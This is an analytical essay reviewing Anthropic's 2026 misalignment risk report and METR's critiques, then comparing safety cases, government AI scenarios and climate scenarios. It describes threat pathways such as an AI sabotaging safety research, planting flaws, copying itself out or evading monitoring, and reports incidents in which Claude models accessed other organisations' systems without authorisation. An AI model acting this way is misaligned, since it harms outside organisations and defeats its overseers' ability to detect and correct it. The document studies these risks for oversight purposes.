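Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and describes the situation as of 15 July. Its section on misalignment mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release.

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could plausibly influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for its models. The definition covers scheming that leaves no visible trace, but not honest mistakes or sloppy work.

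The argument's risk model consists of eight pathways to catastrophe. A misaligned model might sabotage safety research, either by holding back effort in general or by targeting particular projects. It might plant flaws in code or training data to help later models. It might copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside Anthropic without permission. It might undermine research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government.

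Anthropic's Claim 7 is that this list is good enough. Claim 8 is that deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk, because it would be hard to insert undetected and few people would have a motive. That leaves misalignment that arose by accident in training and causes harm by one of the eight pathways. Anthropic divides it into three types, and for each type it multiplies three factors:

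risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

It rates the factors in words.

| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and present in a broad range of situations | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
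| Unknown, severe and present only in particular situations | Claim 4 rates this and the expected harm together as low | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

Anthropic bases Claim 2 on the misbehaviour it has observed. It thinks its models misbehave because they try too hard to complete their tasks, and it has seen no evidence of a hidden goal.

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of evidence. It saw no severe, widespread misalignment in earlier models trained in similar ways. When its researchers deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, the misalignment was easy to notice. Anthropic also considers it somewhat unlikely that the newer models' training processes produced such misalignment without anyone knowing. The tests and audits in its alignment assessment gave misalignment many opportunities to appear. Anthropic judges severe, widespread misalignment "unlikely" based on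 two of these lines, "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two, and "very unlikely" based on all four together.

The evidence for Claim 4 is similar but weaker, because misalignment that appears only in rare situations is harder to find. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough.

Claim 5 depends largely on Anthropic's expectation that a model trying to cause serious harm would try many times. Anthropic also expects that monitoring would cover many of the attempts and that staff would respond once they detected one. If monitoring had an independent 5% chance of catching each attempt, it would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60. But if it did not recognise that type of behaviour at all, repeated attempts would not make detection more likely. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic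 Risk Report*, raises the related concern that the warning signs might look much like the milder misbehaviour that Anthropic already sees and tolerates.

Repetition also helps less against irreversible harm, such as a model copying itself elsewhere, because one success may be enough. Anthropic argues separately that it would probably catch and contain such cases. Mowshowitz was not convinced. He also rejected Claim 6, reasoning that if misalignment were widespread and still unknown, Anthropic's methods would already have failed to find it, so it would be odd to count on them to limit the harm.

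### The claim that supports the others

Most of this reasoning depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Anthropic defines these as a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight used to evaluate and restrain it. Its main evidence for the claim is that the models perform poorly in tests of hidden reasoning and concealed action. If Claim 1 is true, years of finding no severe misalignment are good evidence that there is none. But a badly misaligned model with strong covert capabilities could have produced the same results. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

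This limits how much confidence the four lines of evidence for Claim 3 can provide. Suppose, to simplify, that each is a check that a severely misaligned model has a one-in-three chance of passing. If the checks are independent, such a model has a 1 in 81 chance of passing all four, so passing them would be strong evidence against severe misalignment. But if there is a 10% chance that such a model could hide well enough to pass every check of this type, passing can reduce the odds of severe misalignment by at most a factor of ten, however many checks are added.

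Anthropic's problems with its hacking tests that summer are some evidence of how quickly it notices failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest incident Anthropic had disclosed to it, from April, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

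Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

These incidents count against Claim 5, at least for testing, because staff can't limit the harm from an action they learn about months later. They don't show that Claude was pursuing a hidden goal. The congressional letter also quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 correctly recognised that one action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then convinced itself that they were simulated. A model can evidently do harm without meaning to deceive anyone, a danger that Anthropic's definition of misalignment may not fully cover.

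Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recommend this kind of allowance for the possibility that an argument is flawed. Mowshowitz pointed out that an overall rating of "very low" would also have been inconsistent with Claim 8, which rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", because the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts.

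Mowshowitz also doubted that anyone had strictly defined the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium". Without definitions, nobody can say what evidence would show a rating to be wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers this a problem across the industry. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. It is also hard to tell whether a model scores well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on the test.

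### What METR concluded

METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers called it "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the written evidence and did not test the models or the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

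The next table sets METR's judgements beside the parts of Anthropic's argument that they affect.

| What Anthropic argued | Claims involved | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm from misalignment was unlikely as of July 2026 | Overall conclusion | Probably true |
| The models were not capable enough to cause it | 1 and part of 4 | Limited capabilities are the main reason to accept the conclusion |
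| The models were probably not severely misaligned | 3 and 4 | The report is "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" |
| Monitoring and other safeguards would prevent most of the harm | 5 and 6 | Not the main reason for low risk; monitoring seems weaker than the public evidence suggests |
| The methods would have revealed a serious problem | 1, 3 and 4 | METR is not confident that they would detect a higher risk |

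METR's doubt about the methods is the most damaging of these judgements. If Anthropic's methods would have given much the same results whether the risk was low or high, the results are weak evidence about which it was, and the case for low risk has to rest on something else. METR rested it on the models' limited ability to carry out a catastrophe.

METR's reviewers had access to the internal version of the report, and some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that monitoring was weaker than a reader of the published report would conclude. There may be good security reasons for keeping such examples private, but omitting them made the public argument look stronger than the full one, and public readers could not have corrected for this without METR's review.

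METR had made similar criticisms before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how likely the alignment assessment was to detect real misalignment. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating research.

Anthropic had conceded some of these points in the August report. The limitations it lists include that models may have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly as they get larger. Each is a defeater for one or more of the main claims. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but it left them largely unanswered and still expressed more confidence than METR thought the evidence allowed.

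Anthropic also gave METR more access to its internal tools and systems. According to the Japanese editor Kanehiro Akinai (2026), the company announced on 15 October that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access as its own risk assessors, and that it would have no veto over METR's published analysis. METR did its October review too early to benefit from this access. Under the newer terms, Anthropic can still redact confidential information, but METR can disclose the redactions and say whether the missing material affected its findings.

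### A right conclusion from a weak argument

If METR is right, Anthropic reached a true conclusion partly for reasons that don't support it. This may not have mattered much for a decision made in July 2026, but it matters more for the next model, because the reason that does support the conclusion weakens as models improve.

An invented calculation using Anthropic's three factors shows how this could happen. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is severely misaligned, a 0.1% chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it were, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it:

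0.2 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

If a more capable successor has a 10% chance of being able to cause the catastrophe, and nothing else changes, the risk becomes:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%

The risk is now a hundred times higher, but the alignment tests would give the same results and the monitoring would catch the same things. A company that had credited its alignment training for the earlier low risk could copy the old argument into its next report without noticing that anything was wrong.

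The available measurements suggest that capabilities were growing quickly. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, a model has to diagnose the causes of research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, while Anthropic thinks about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. The test measures research ability, which is directly relevant to the pathways that involve sabotaging research but is only part of what a model would need to cause a catastrophe.

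Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as less confident in an assessment of Model 2 than it was in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. An argument based on limited capabilities needs such tests to show when a model has passed those limits.

In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's separate section on automated research, this time with much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which Anthropic defines as AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The two organisations disagreed about how close the models were to this threshold, at which Anthropic's own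 rules call for more caution.

Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm is still a legitimate safety case, even without proof that the model is well intentioned. But anyone making this argument needs to state which ability would invalidate it and how they would know that a model had acquired that ability. Mowshowitz asked for something similar on the pathway where a model plants flaws in code. Anthropic had written that it could provide further protection if necessary, and Mowshowitz wanted it to commit in advance to what would make that protection necessary.

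Anthropic had used a helpful format for this a year earlier, in its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). For each pathway, the report stated how much reassurance came from the model's limited capabilities, from its goals and inclinations, from Anthropic's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour, and from other factors. A reader could set aside the reassurance from limited capabilities and see what was left. The report also acknowledged that its evidence gave less reassurance about harm from a single action than about plans that needed long, reliable execution and concealment.

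### The Nimrod safety case

*The Nimrod Review*, a 2009 British inquiry report by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, describes what can happen when the people writing a safety case are already sure that the system is safe. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and ignited on a hot pipe, a danger that had been present in the aircraft's design for decades. BAE Systems had led work on a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. The review concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

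Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was already safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case became a paperwork exercise that documented this belief without testing it. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without having read BAE's reports.

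The Nimrod's 30 years of flying and Anthropic's experience with earlier models were both real evidence of safety, but neither could rule out a fault that would cause harm only in conditions that had not yet occurred. Anthropic's record is also much shorter, and its models change far more from one to the next than a Nimrod did from one year to the next. In other respects Anthropic did better, because it published its doubts, gave its reviewers unflattering examples, and was reviewed by people who had evidently read the report.

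Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of setting out to prove safety. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written mainly by the people who knew the equipment. Anthropic's staff know their models, but the 186-page report is a lot for an official or a board member to check. Even Mowshowitz, who reads such documents routinely, found it hard going and apologised in advance for any misinterpretations.

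### Putting a number on confidence

A single figure for confidence in the whole argument would be much easier to use than 186 pages. Engineers have proposed many ways to calculate one. Typically, an assessor scores each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the scores into a level of confidence in the top claim. In a 2017 paper, NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve such methods, including several that used Bayesian networks. They altered the inventors' own examples and found that every method could give implausible results. The inventors had mostly supported their methods by showing that one example gave a sensible answer, without experiments or comparisons with past safety cases.

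A reasonable-looking formula for combining confidence scores can give the wrong answer. Suppose an argument needs ten sub-claims to be true, and an assessor is 99% confident in nine of them and knows that the tenth is false. Averaging the scores gives 89% confidence in the argument, even though it fails. Multiplying them correctly gives zero. But multiplication can also give too low a confidence in a long argument, as Soares suspected it had with Carlsmith's. Fifty sub-claims at 99% each would get only 61%, even if one body of evidence established nearly all of them.

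Steve Barrett and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with AI in a 2025 paper, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They tried to quantify their confidence in an argument that a model could not help with serious cyber attacks. They found the numbers hard to justify, but trying to produce them exposed weaknesses in the argument that they could then repair. They also suggested using several instances of a language model as a Delphi panel to estimate confidence in the lowest-level claims. As with SaferAI's five simulated specialists, this would make the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate.

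Barrett and colleagues' proposal for ranking defeaters is more immediately useful. They recommend starting with the objections that would do the most damage to the top claim, since no company can investigate them all. For Anthropic, the first would clearly be the objection that Claim 1 is false, because so many of the other claims would fail with it. Another month spent testing whether models can conceal what they are doing would probably improve the argument more than another month spent looking for misbehaviour with methods that assume they can't.

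## Official scenarios without probabilities

A safety case supports one conclusion about one AI system, but government planners have to write policies that will last for years without knowing what AI will be able to do by then. Some now use sets of four or five contrasting scenarios, without stating how likely each one is. *AI 2027* was a single detailed story, and readers took its date as a prediction. Scenario sets are meant to avoid this by giving each future equal prominence.

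### How the UK built its first set

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers and officials, wrote five AI scenarios for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) made them public almost a year and a half later.

GO-Science began by looking for "critical uncertainties", which are factors that matter a great deal and are hard to predict. Research and expert workshops produced 27, which its staff grouped into five:

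- what AI systems can do (capability)
- who owns them, who can get access to them, and what limits their supply
- how safe they are
- how much people and businesses use them
- how well countries cooperate

GO-Science then described two extreme outcomes in 2030 for each uncertainty. For capability, the low extreme is AI that improves gradually and works under human oversight, and the high extreme is AI that can improve itself and set its own goals. The five uncertainties gave 32 possible combinations. The team compared every pair of outcomes and discarded combinations that seemed incoherent or implausible, which left 13. Experts voted for the ones they found most diverse and interesting, and GO-Science wrote up five as narratives, scoring each from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

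| Scenario | Capability | Safety | Access | Cooperation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Officials can test a policy by asking how it would work in each scenario. Suppose a department wants to license anyone who develops a highly capable model. In the Knife's Edge scenario, a few companies control such models, and inspectors could visit them all. In the Wild West scenario, the many developers include authoritarian states, and British licensing rules would cover few of them. The department might keep the licence but also spend money on defences against models it cannot license. GO-Science similarly concluded that in scenarios with powerful open-source AI, rules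 may have to cover anyone who develops or uses a system, as well as its original creators.

GO-Science left new British policies out of the scenarios so that officials could add their own. It thought it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, so the scenarios could not also serve as forecasts. It also left out any largely favourable future to make the tests hard. When researchers showed the scenarios to members of the public, participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, which is unsurprising because none of the scenarios was largely favourable.

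The table also has no future in which countries cooperate closely, so a policy that depends on this would look weak in every test. GO-Science attached no probabilities, but it did judge likelihood when it threw out 19 combinations. The vote may have introduced its own bias, since interesting futures are not necessarily likely.

### The OECD's four trajectories

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, published a simpler set of scenarios in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how fast AI capabilities improve. It is a working paper, so its conclusions are not the OECD's official position.

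Each trajectory has a rule for extending METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Hobbs and colleagues started with a doubling time of seven months and with software tasks that take a person 137 minutes, which AI completed in half of its attempts. The last column of the table shows the result of each rule for November 2026, counting from October 2025, when they stopped collecting evidence.

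| Trajectory | What it assumes | Historical comparison | Software task length, mid-2030 | Same rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Task length doubles once more, then stops growing | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 | 4 hours | 4 to 5 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s | 2 days | About 7 hours |
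| Progress Continues | Doublings keep taking seven months | Computer chips | 24 days | About 8 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Cost of DNA sequencing | Over a month | About 9 hours |

The days in the table appear to be 24 hours long. Eight doublings of 137 minutes come to about 585 hours, which is 24 full days or 73 eight-hour working days. A reader who takes "24 days" to mean working days will therefore underestimate the figure in the Progress Continues scenario by about a factor of three.

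Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities to the four scenarios and judged that the evidence could not exclude any of them. The experts they consulted expected performance in line with Progress Slows or Progress Continues, but had little confidence in this, and some also found the extreme scenarios plausible. These expectations are reported in a short chapter near the end, so a policymaker who reads only the summary will miss them.

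The OECD's page *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* describes the trajectories as a contribution to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In that report, Bengio and colleagues likewise treat slower, steady and much faster progress as plausible before 2030, without saying how likely each is.

### What had happened by December 2026

Software ability has grown faster than any of the four rules allowed. METR researchers published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every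 3.6 months. Progress Accelerates, the fastest rule, gives nine hours for November 2026, less than a quarter of a 40-hour week. METR has changed its set of tasks since 2025, which may account for some of the gap. But its estimate was already about 12 hours in February 2026, when the OECD paper came out, and Progress Accelerates doesn't reach 12 hours until early 2027.

Much of the error comes from the choice of trend. The seven-month doubling time described METR's data since 2019, but the more recent data suggested a doubling time about half as long. If Hobbs and colleagues had continued the faster trend, "Progress Continues" would have given roughly 28 hours for November 2026. Assuming that "current trends continue" requires a judgment about which trend is current, even though the phrase sounds neutral.

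AI models have improved less at work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. These results look more like the Progress Slows or Progress Continues scenario. Hobbs and colleagues expected that progress might be uneven and described eight variations, but an official who remembers only the four headings will have trouble saying which scenario the world is in.

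Progress Stalls can be ruled out as written, because it has AI in 2030 closely resembling the AI of 2025. Progress could still stop next year, but at a much higher level than in 2025. Nobody gave the scenario a probability, so its failure doesn't lower anyone's forecasting score, but there is also no obvious occasion to withdraw it. Officials may therefore go on testing policies against a future that can no longer happen.

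### The UK's second set

In June 2026, GO-Science replaced its scenarios with those in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which treats job losses as a separate, sixth uncertainty and again states that likelihoods are outside its scope. Progress slows in two of the new scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier. It continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, where AI matches most people at most mental tasks. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks from 2029 and secretly pursues its own goals.

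Some of the changes corrected the 2023 scenarios. GO-Science had given AI Disrupts the Workforce a score of 3 for use, but it gave the successor a 5 because jobs cannot disappear on a large scale unless a great many firms adopt AI. It also merged two of the old scenarios into Take-Off and added Augmented Growth partly to show more of the opportunities. Finally, it redefined the lowest capability score so that even a 1 means systems substantially better than those of 2026. This excludes a complete stall from the set, which is in effect a sensible judgement about likelihood.

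The new scenarios may also become outdated quickly. In the middle two, by 2030 AI completes tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer. If models can now do tasks that take a week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, they will reach four weeks around the middle of 2027, at least in software. The *AI 2027* team's November forecast also puts largely automated AI research in 2027, two years before Take-Off begins. A department whose plans hold up in all five scenarios would still not have tested them against automation that early.

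The three official documents were not written independently, so they support one another less than their similarity suggests. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and thanked the report's writing team for their input. Hobbs was then one of the outside experts who advised GO-Science, whose document cites both earlier ones.

#### Did any set change a decision?

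GO-Science reports that departments have used its first scenarios widely and that they are "in regular demand". This is evidence that officials find the scenarios useful, but it doesn't identify any policy that they changed.

The most detailed published example comes from the Department of Health and Social Care. Its staff took high AI capability as given, so they used only the three of GO-Science's five scenarios that assume it. They worked out what each would mean for patients, staff and the cost of depending on foreign suppliers, then revised the scenarios after interviewing clinicians, regulators and AI companies. The published account does not name a policy that the department adopted, dropped or altered as a result. GO-Science had declined to say which scenarios deserved most attention, which left the department to judge their likelihood itself.

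### Choosing a policy without probabilities

An official can compare policies across a set of futures by calculating each policy's regret, which is how much more it costs than the best available policy in the same future. In this invented example, policy A waits for more evidence about AI and policy B pays for safeguards now. The costs are in millions of pounds.

| | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
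|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of A | 0 | 20 | 100 | |
| Cost of B | 10 | 15 | 40 | |
| Regret of A | 0 | 5 | 60 | 60 |
| Regret of B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An official who wants to keep the largest regret as small as possible chooses B, because B can turn out at most £10 million worse than A, while A can turn out £60 million worse than B.

This choice depends on which futures are in the table. If the official removes the last one as far-fetched, the largest regret falls to 5 for A and stays at 10 for B, so the official would choose A. The official would also choose A after adding a fourth future to the original three, in which the safeguards block a valuable technology and B costs 70 while A costs nothing, because B's largest regret would rise to 70. The people who choose the scenarios can therefore determine the result before anyone discusses a policy. This is a good reason to worry about a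 set with no favourable futures.

The method also gives an unlikely future as much influence as a likely one. Suppose progress has a 90% chance of slowing, a 9% chance of continuing and a 1% chance of accelerating. The average cost is then £2.8 million for A and £10.75 million for B, but B is still the better choice in the regret table. An official can take likelihood into account without knowing exact probabilities. With these costs, B is cheaper on average whenever acceleration has more than a one-in-seven chance, however the remaining probability is divided, so an official who is sure the chance is higher than that can choose B.

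Robust decision making, developed at RAND, is a fuller version of this approach. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) used computers to test candidate policies against very large numbers of futures instead of a hand-picked few. The analyst starts with a proposed policy, varies all the uncertain assumptions together, and looks for what the failures have in common. Likelihoods are considered only at the end, when people know which ones matter. For a water agency in southern California, RAND analysts found that the existing plan did badly mainly when three things coincided: rainfall dropped sharply, imported supplies shrank and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could then ask how plausible that combination was and what it would cost to prepare for it.

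The result is often a plan that changes as evidence arrives. In the example above, a policy C might begin like A and switch to safeguards if signs of acceleration appear. If it cost 2, 17 and 48 in the three futures, its largest regret would be 8, smaller than that of either A or B. But C would need a warning sign that arrives early enough, and AI developers hold much of the relevant evidence privately. Robust decision making also needs a model that can calculate how each policy performs in thousands of futures. Water engineers have good models of rivers and reservoirs, but nobody has a comparably reliable model of AI progress and its effects on society. Running a less reliable model thousands of times would explore the assumptions built into it and might still miss what happens.

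### Climate researchers had this argument first

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It called them equally sound and gave no probabilities. The IPCC then used them to project warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C over the century.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is "dangerous" climate change?* (2001) that a government deciding how much to spend on preventing 5.8°C of warming has to know whether that outcome is reasonably likely or extremely remote. If the experts decline to say, he argued, officials and lobbyists will make their own, worse guesses. Treating the scenarios as equally likely doesn't make every amount of warming equally likely. Suppose emissions can be 1, 2 or 3 units, each unit warms the planet by 1, 2 or 3 degrees, and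 all nine combinations are equally likely. Five of them give 3 degrees or less, and only one gives 9.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices and that there are no repeated experiments from which to calculate their odds. They feared that invented probabilities would hide real uncertainty by making experts appear to agree. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction estimates for AI, and it has the same difficulty, since people still have to act. Schneider's prediction came true within months, when the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper (2001) gave the scenarios equal weight and calculated a 90% chance of warming between 1.7°C and 4.9°C.

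#### "Business as usual"

A later generation of climate scenarios included a pathway called RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it reaches in 2100. Its developers intended it as a high-emissions case. But it was the only one of the four main pathways without a target for limiting emissions, and many researchers and journalists came to call it "business as usual", meaning what would happen without further action on emissions.

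The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this in *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading* (2020). RCP8.5 assumed a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100 and led to nearly 5°C of warming, while they thought existing policies were leading to about 3°C. They wanted researchers to keep using the pathway but label it as an unlikely worst case. They also wanted scenario authors to say how likely the other pathways were, so that people planning for a typical future would stop using an extreme one.

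In *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020), Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5. They found that total emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of the pathway, and thought it remained the best match until the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters replied that much of this agreement came from land-use emissions, such as those from clearing forests, and that projections for fossil fuels were well below RCP8.5. Their reply is strong because the pathway's extreme warming comes mostly from fossil fuels. Other defenders pointed out that the planet could warm more than expected for a given amount of emissions, for example if thawing soils release carbon. This is a good reason to study very high warming, but it doesn't make a fivefold increase in coal use more likely. In 2021 the IPCC judged the likelihood of such high emissions to be low.

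Officials could easily treat the OECD's Progress Continues scenario as the default because of its name, as happened with RCP8.5, the climate scenario often called "business as usual". Planning around RCP8.5 led officials to expect more emissions than were likely, but planning around a seven-month doubling time will lead them to expect software agents less capable than the ones they already have.

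Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed the newest set of climate scenarios, for the seventh round of an international comparison of climate models. The seven scenarios range from high to very low emissions and have no probabilities attached. The team lowered the top of the range because cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions had made the old extreme implausible. They also dropped many of the old low pathways, which emissions in the 2020s had already exceeded. They therefore accepted part of Hausfather and Peters's criticism, but not their proposal to state likelihoods. Lowering the top of the range will still affect anyone who compares policies by their largest regret. For an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall, a cheaper wall may now have the smallest maximum regret, just as policy A did once the most extreme future was removed.

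## Experiments on whether structured methods improve judgement

Governments that publish sets of scenarios assume that officials plan better when they consider several futures instead of one. People who build argument maps and Bayesian networks or estimate probabilities make similar assumptions about their methods. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions, mostly on questions whose answers were already known or soon became known.

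Many of the experiments report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. If a method raises scores by one standard deviation, a typical person who uses it scores higher than about 84% of people who don't. With a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, the figure is about 58%.

### Argument maps and Bayesian networks

At the University of Melbourne, the philosopher Tim van Gelder taught students to draw arguments as diagrams of claims and reasons. Over one semester, their scores on a standard test of critical thinking rose by about 0.8 standard deviations, well above the gains in most other courses. But the students had chosen the course and practised a great deal in it, so the diagrams may explain only part of the gain.

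Simon Cullen and colleagues (2018) found that Princeton students who took a seminar on argument mapping improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than students who did not take it, measured on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The students were not assigned to the two groups at random. The questions resemble one part of AI risk assessment, checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but they don't test whether someone can spot a missing danger or judge how likely a premise is.

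BARD is a web program that helps groups build Bayesian networks. It provides short online courses, step-by-step guidance, a Delphi-style discussion and help with explaining the finished network in a written report. In *BARD*, Nicholson and Korb (2020) report that the program improved problem solving, reasoning and collaboration in initial experiments. In one of these, teams using BARD outscored people working alone without it by more than a standard deviation, but that comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of having teammates. A laboratory experiment by Nicole Cruz and colleagues (2020) comes closer to isolating the software's effect, because everyone worked alone. Beginners who used BARD found the correct answers more often than people who had received only general training in probability.

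Both experiments used invented puzzles that supplied the facts and probabilities needed for a correct answer. People evidently make mistakes when they combine many probabilities in their heads, and software can prevent these mistakes. An analyst of AI risk must first find the probabilities and decide which variables belong in the network, and the MTAIR team got stuck at this stage.

### A popular intelligence method

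Intelligence agencies have taught "analysis of competing hypotheses" for decades. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. The analyst marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to stop analysts from collecting support for their first idea.

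Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half had recently been trained in it and used it, and the other half worked however they liked. Each analyst judged the probability that a person belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given how common certain characteristics were in each tribe. The correct probabilities could be calculated from this information. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of the untrained analysts.

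The method may lose information by sorting evidence into "consistent" and "inconsistent". Suppose a person belongs to one of two equally large tribes, and that 90% of the first tribe and 30% of the second own a boat. Owning a boat is consistent with belonging to either tribe, so it may make no difference to the table. But by Bayes' theorem, a person who owns a boat has a 75% chance of belonging to the first tribe.

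Two simple corrections helped much more than the training. Many analysts had given probabilities that did not add up to 100%, so Mandel and colleagues replaced each of these sets with the nearest set that did. For example, 50%, 40%, 30% and 30% would become 37.5%, 27.5%, 17.5% and 17.5%. They then averaged the results across analysts. Together, the two corrections cut the average error by 61%.

Risk modellers could easily make both corrections, but they should expect less from them. Averaging works well when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. If a whole panel underestimates how fast AI will improve, the average estimate will be too low as well.

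### One story or several

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. The second event requires the first plus an invasion, but its average estimate was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the suspension alone.

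This is the conjunction effect. The invasion gives a reason for the suspension, and people judge an event more likely when they can picture how it would happen. Critics of Tversky and Kahneman's better-known experiments argue that participants misread the questions. Someone comparing "Linda is a bank teller" with "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" may take the first to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. This objection is weaker for the diplomatic question, because each forecaster saw only one version.

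A written AI scenario adds hundreds of such details. A rise in a reader's estimate does not show whether the reader has learnt of a route to disaster they had never considered, or has made the forecasters' mistake and been swayed only by details such as a company's name and the months in which events happen.

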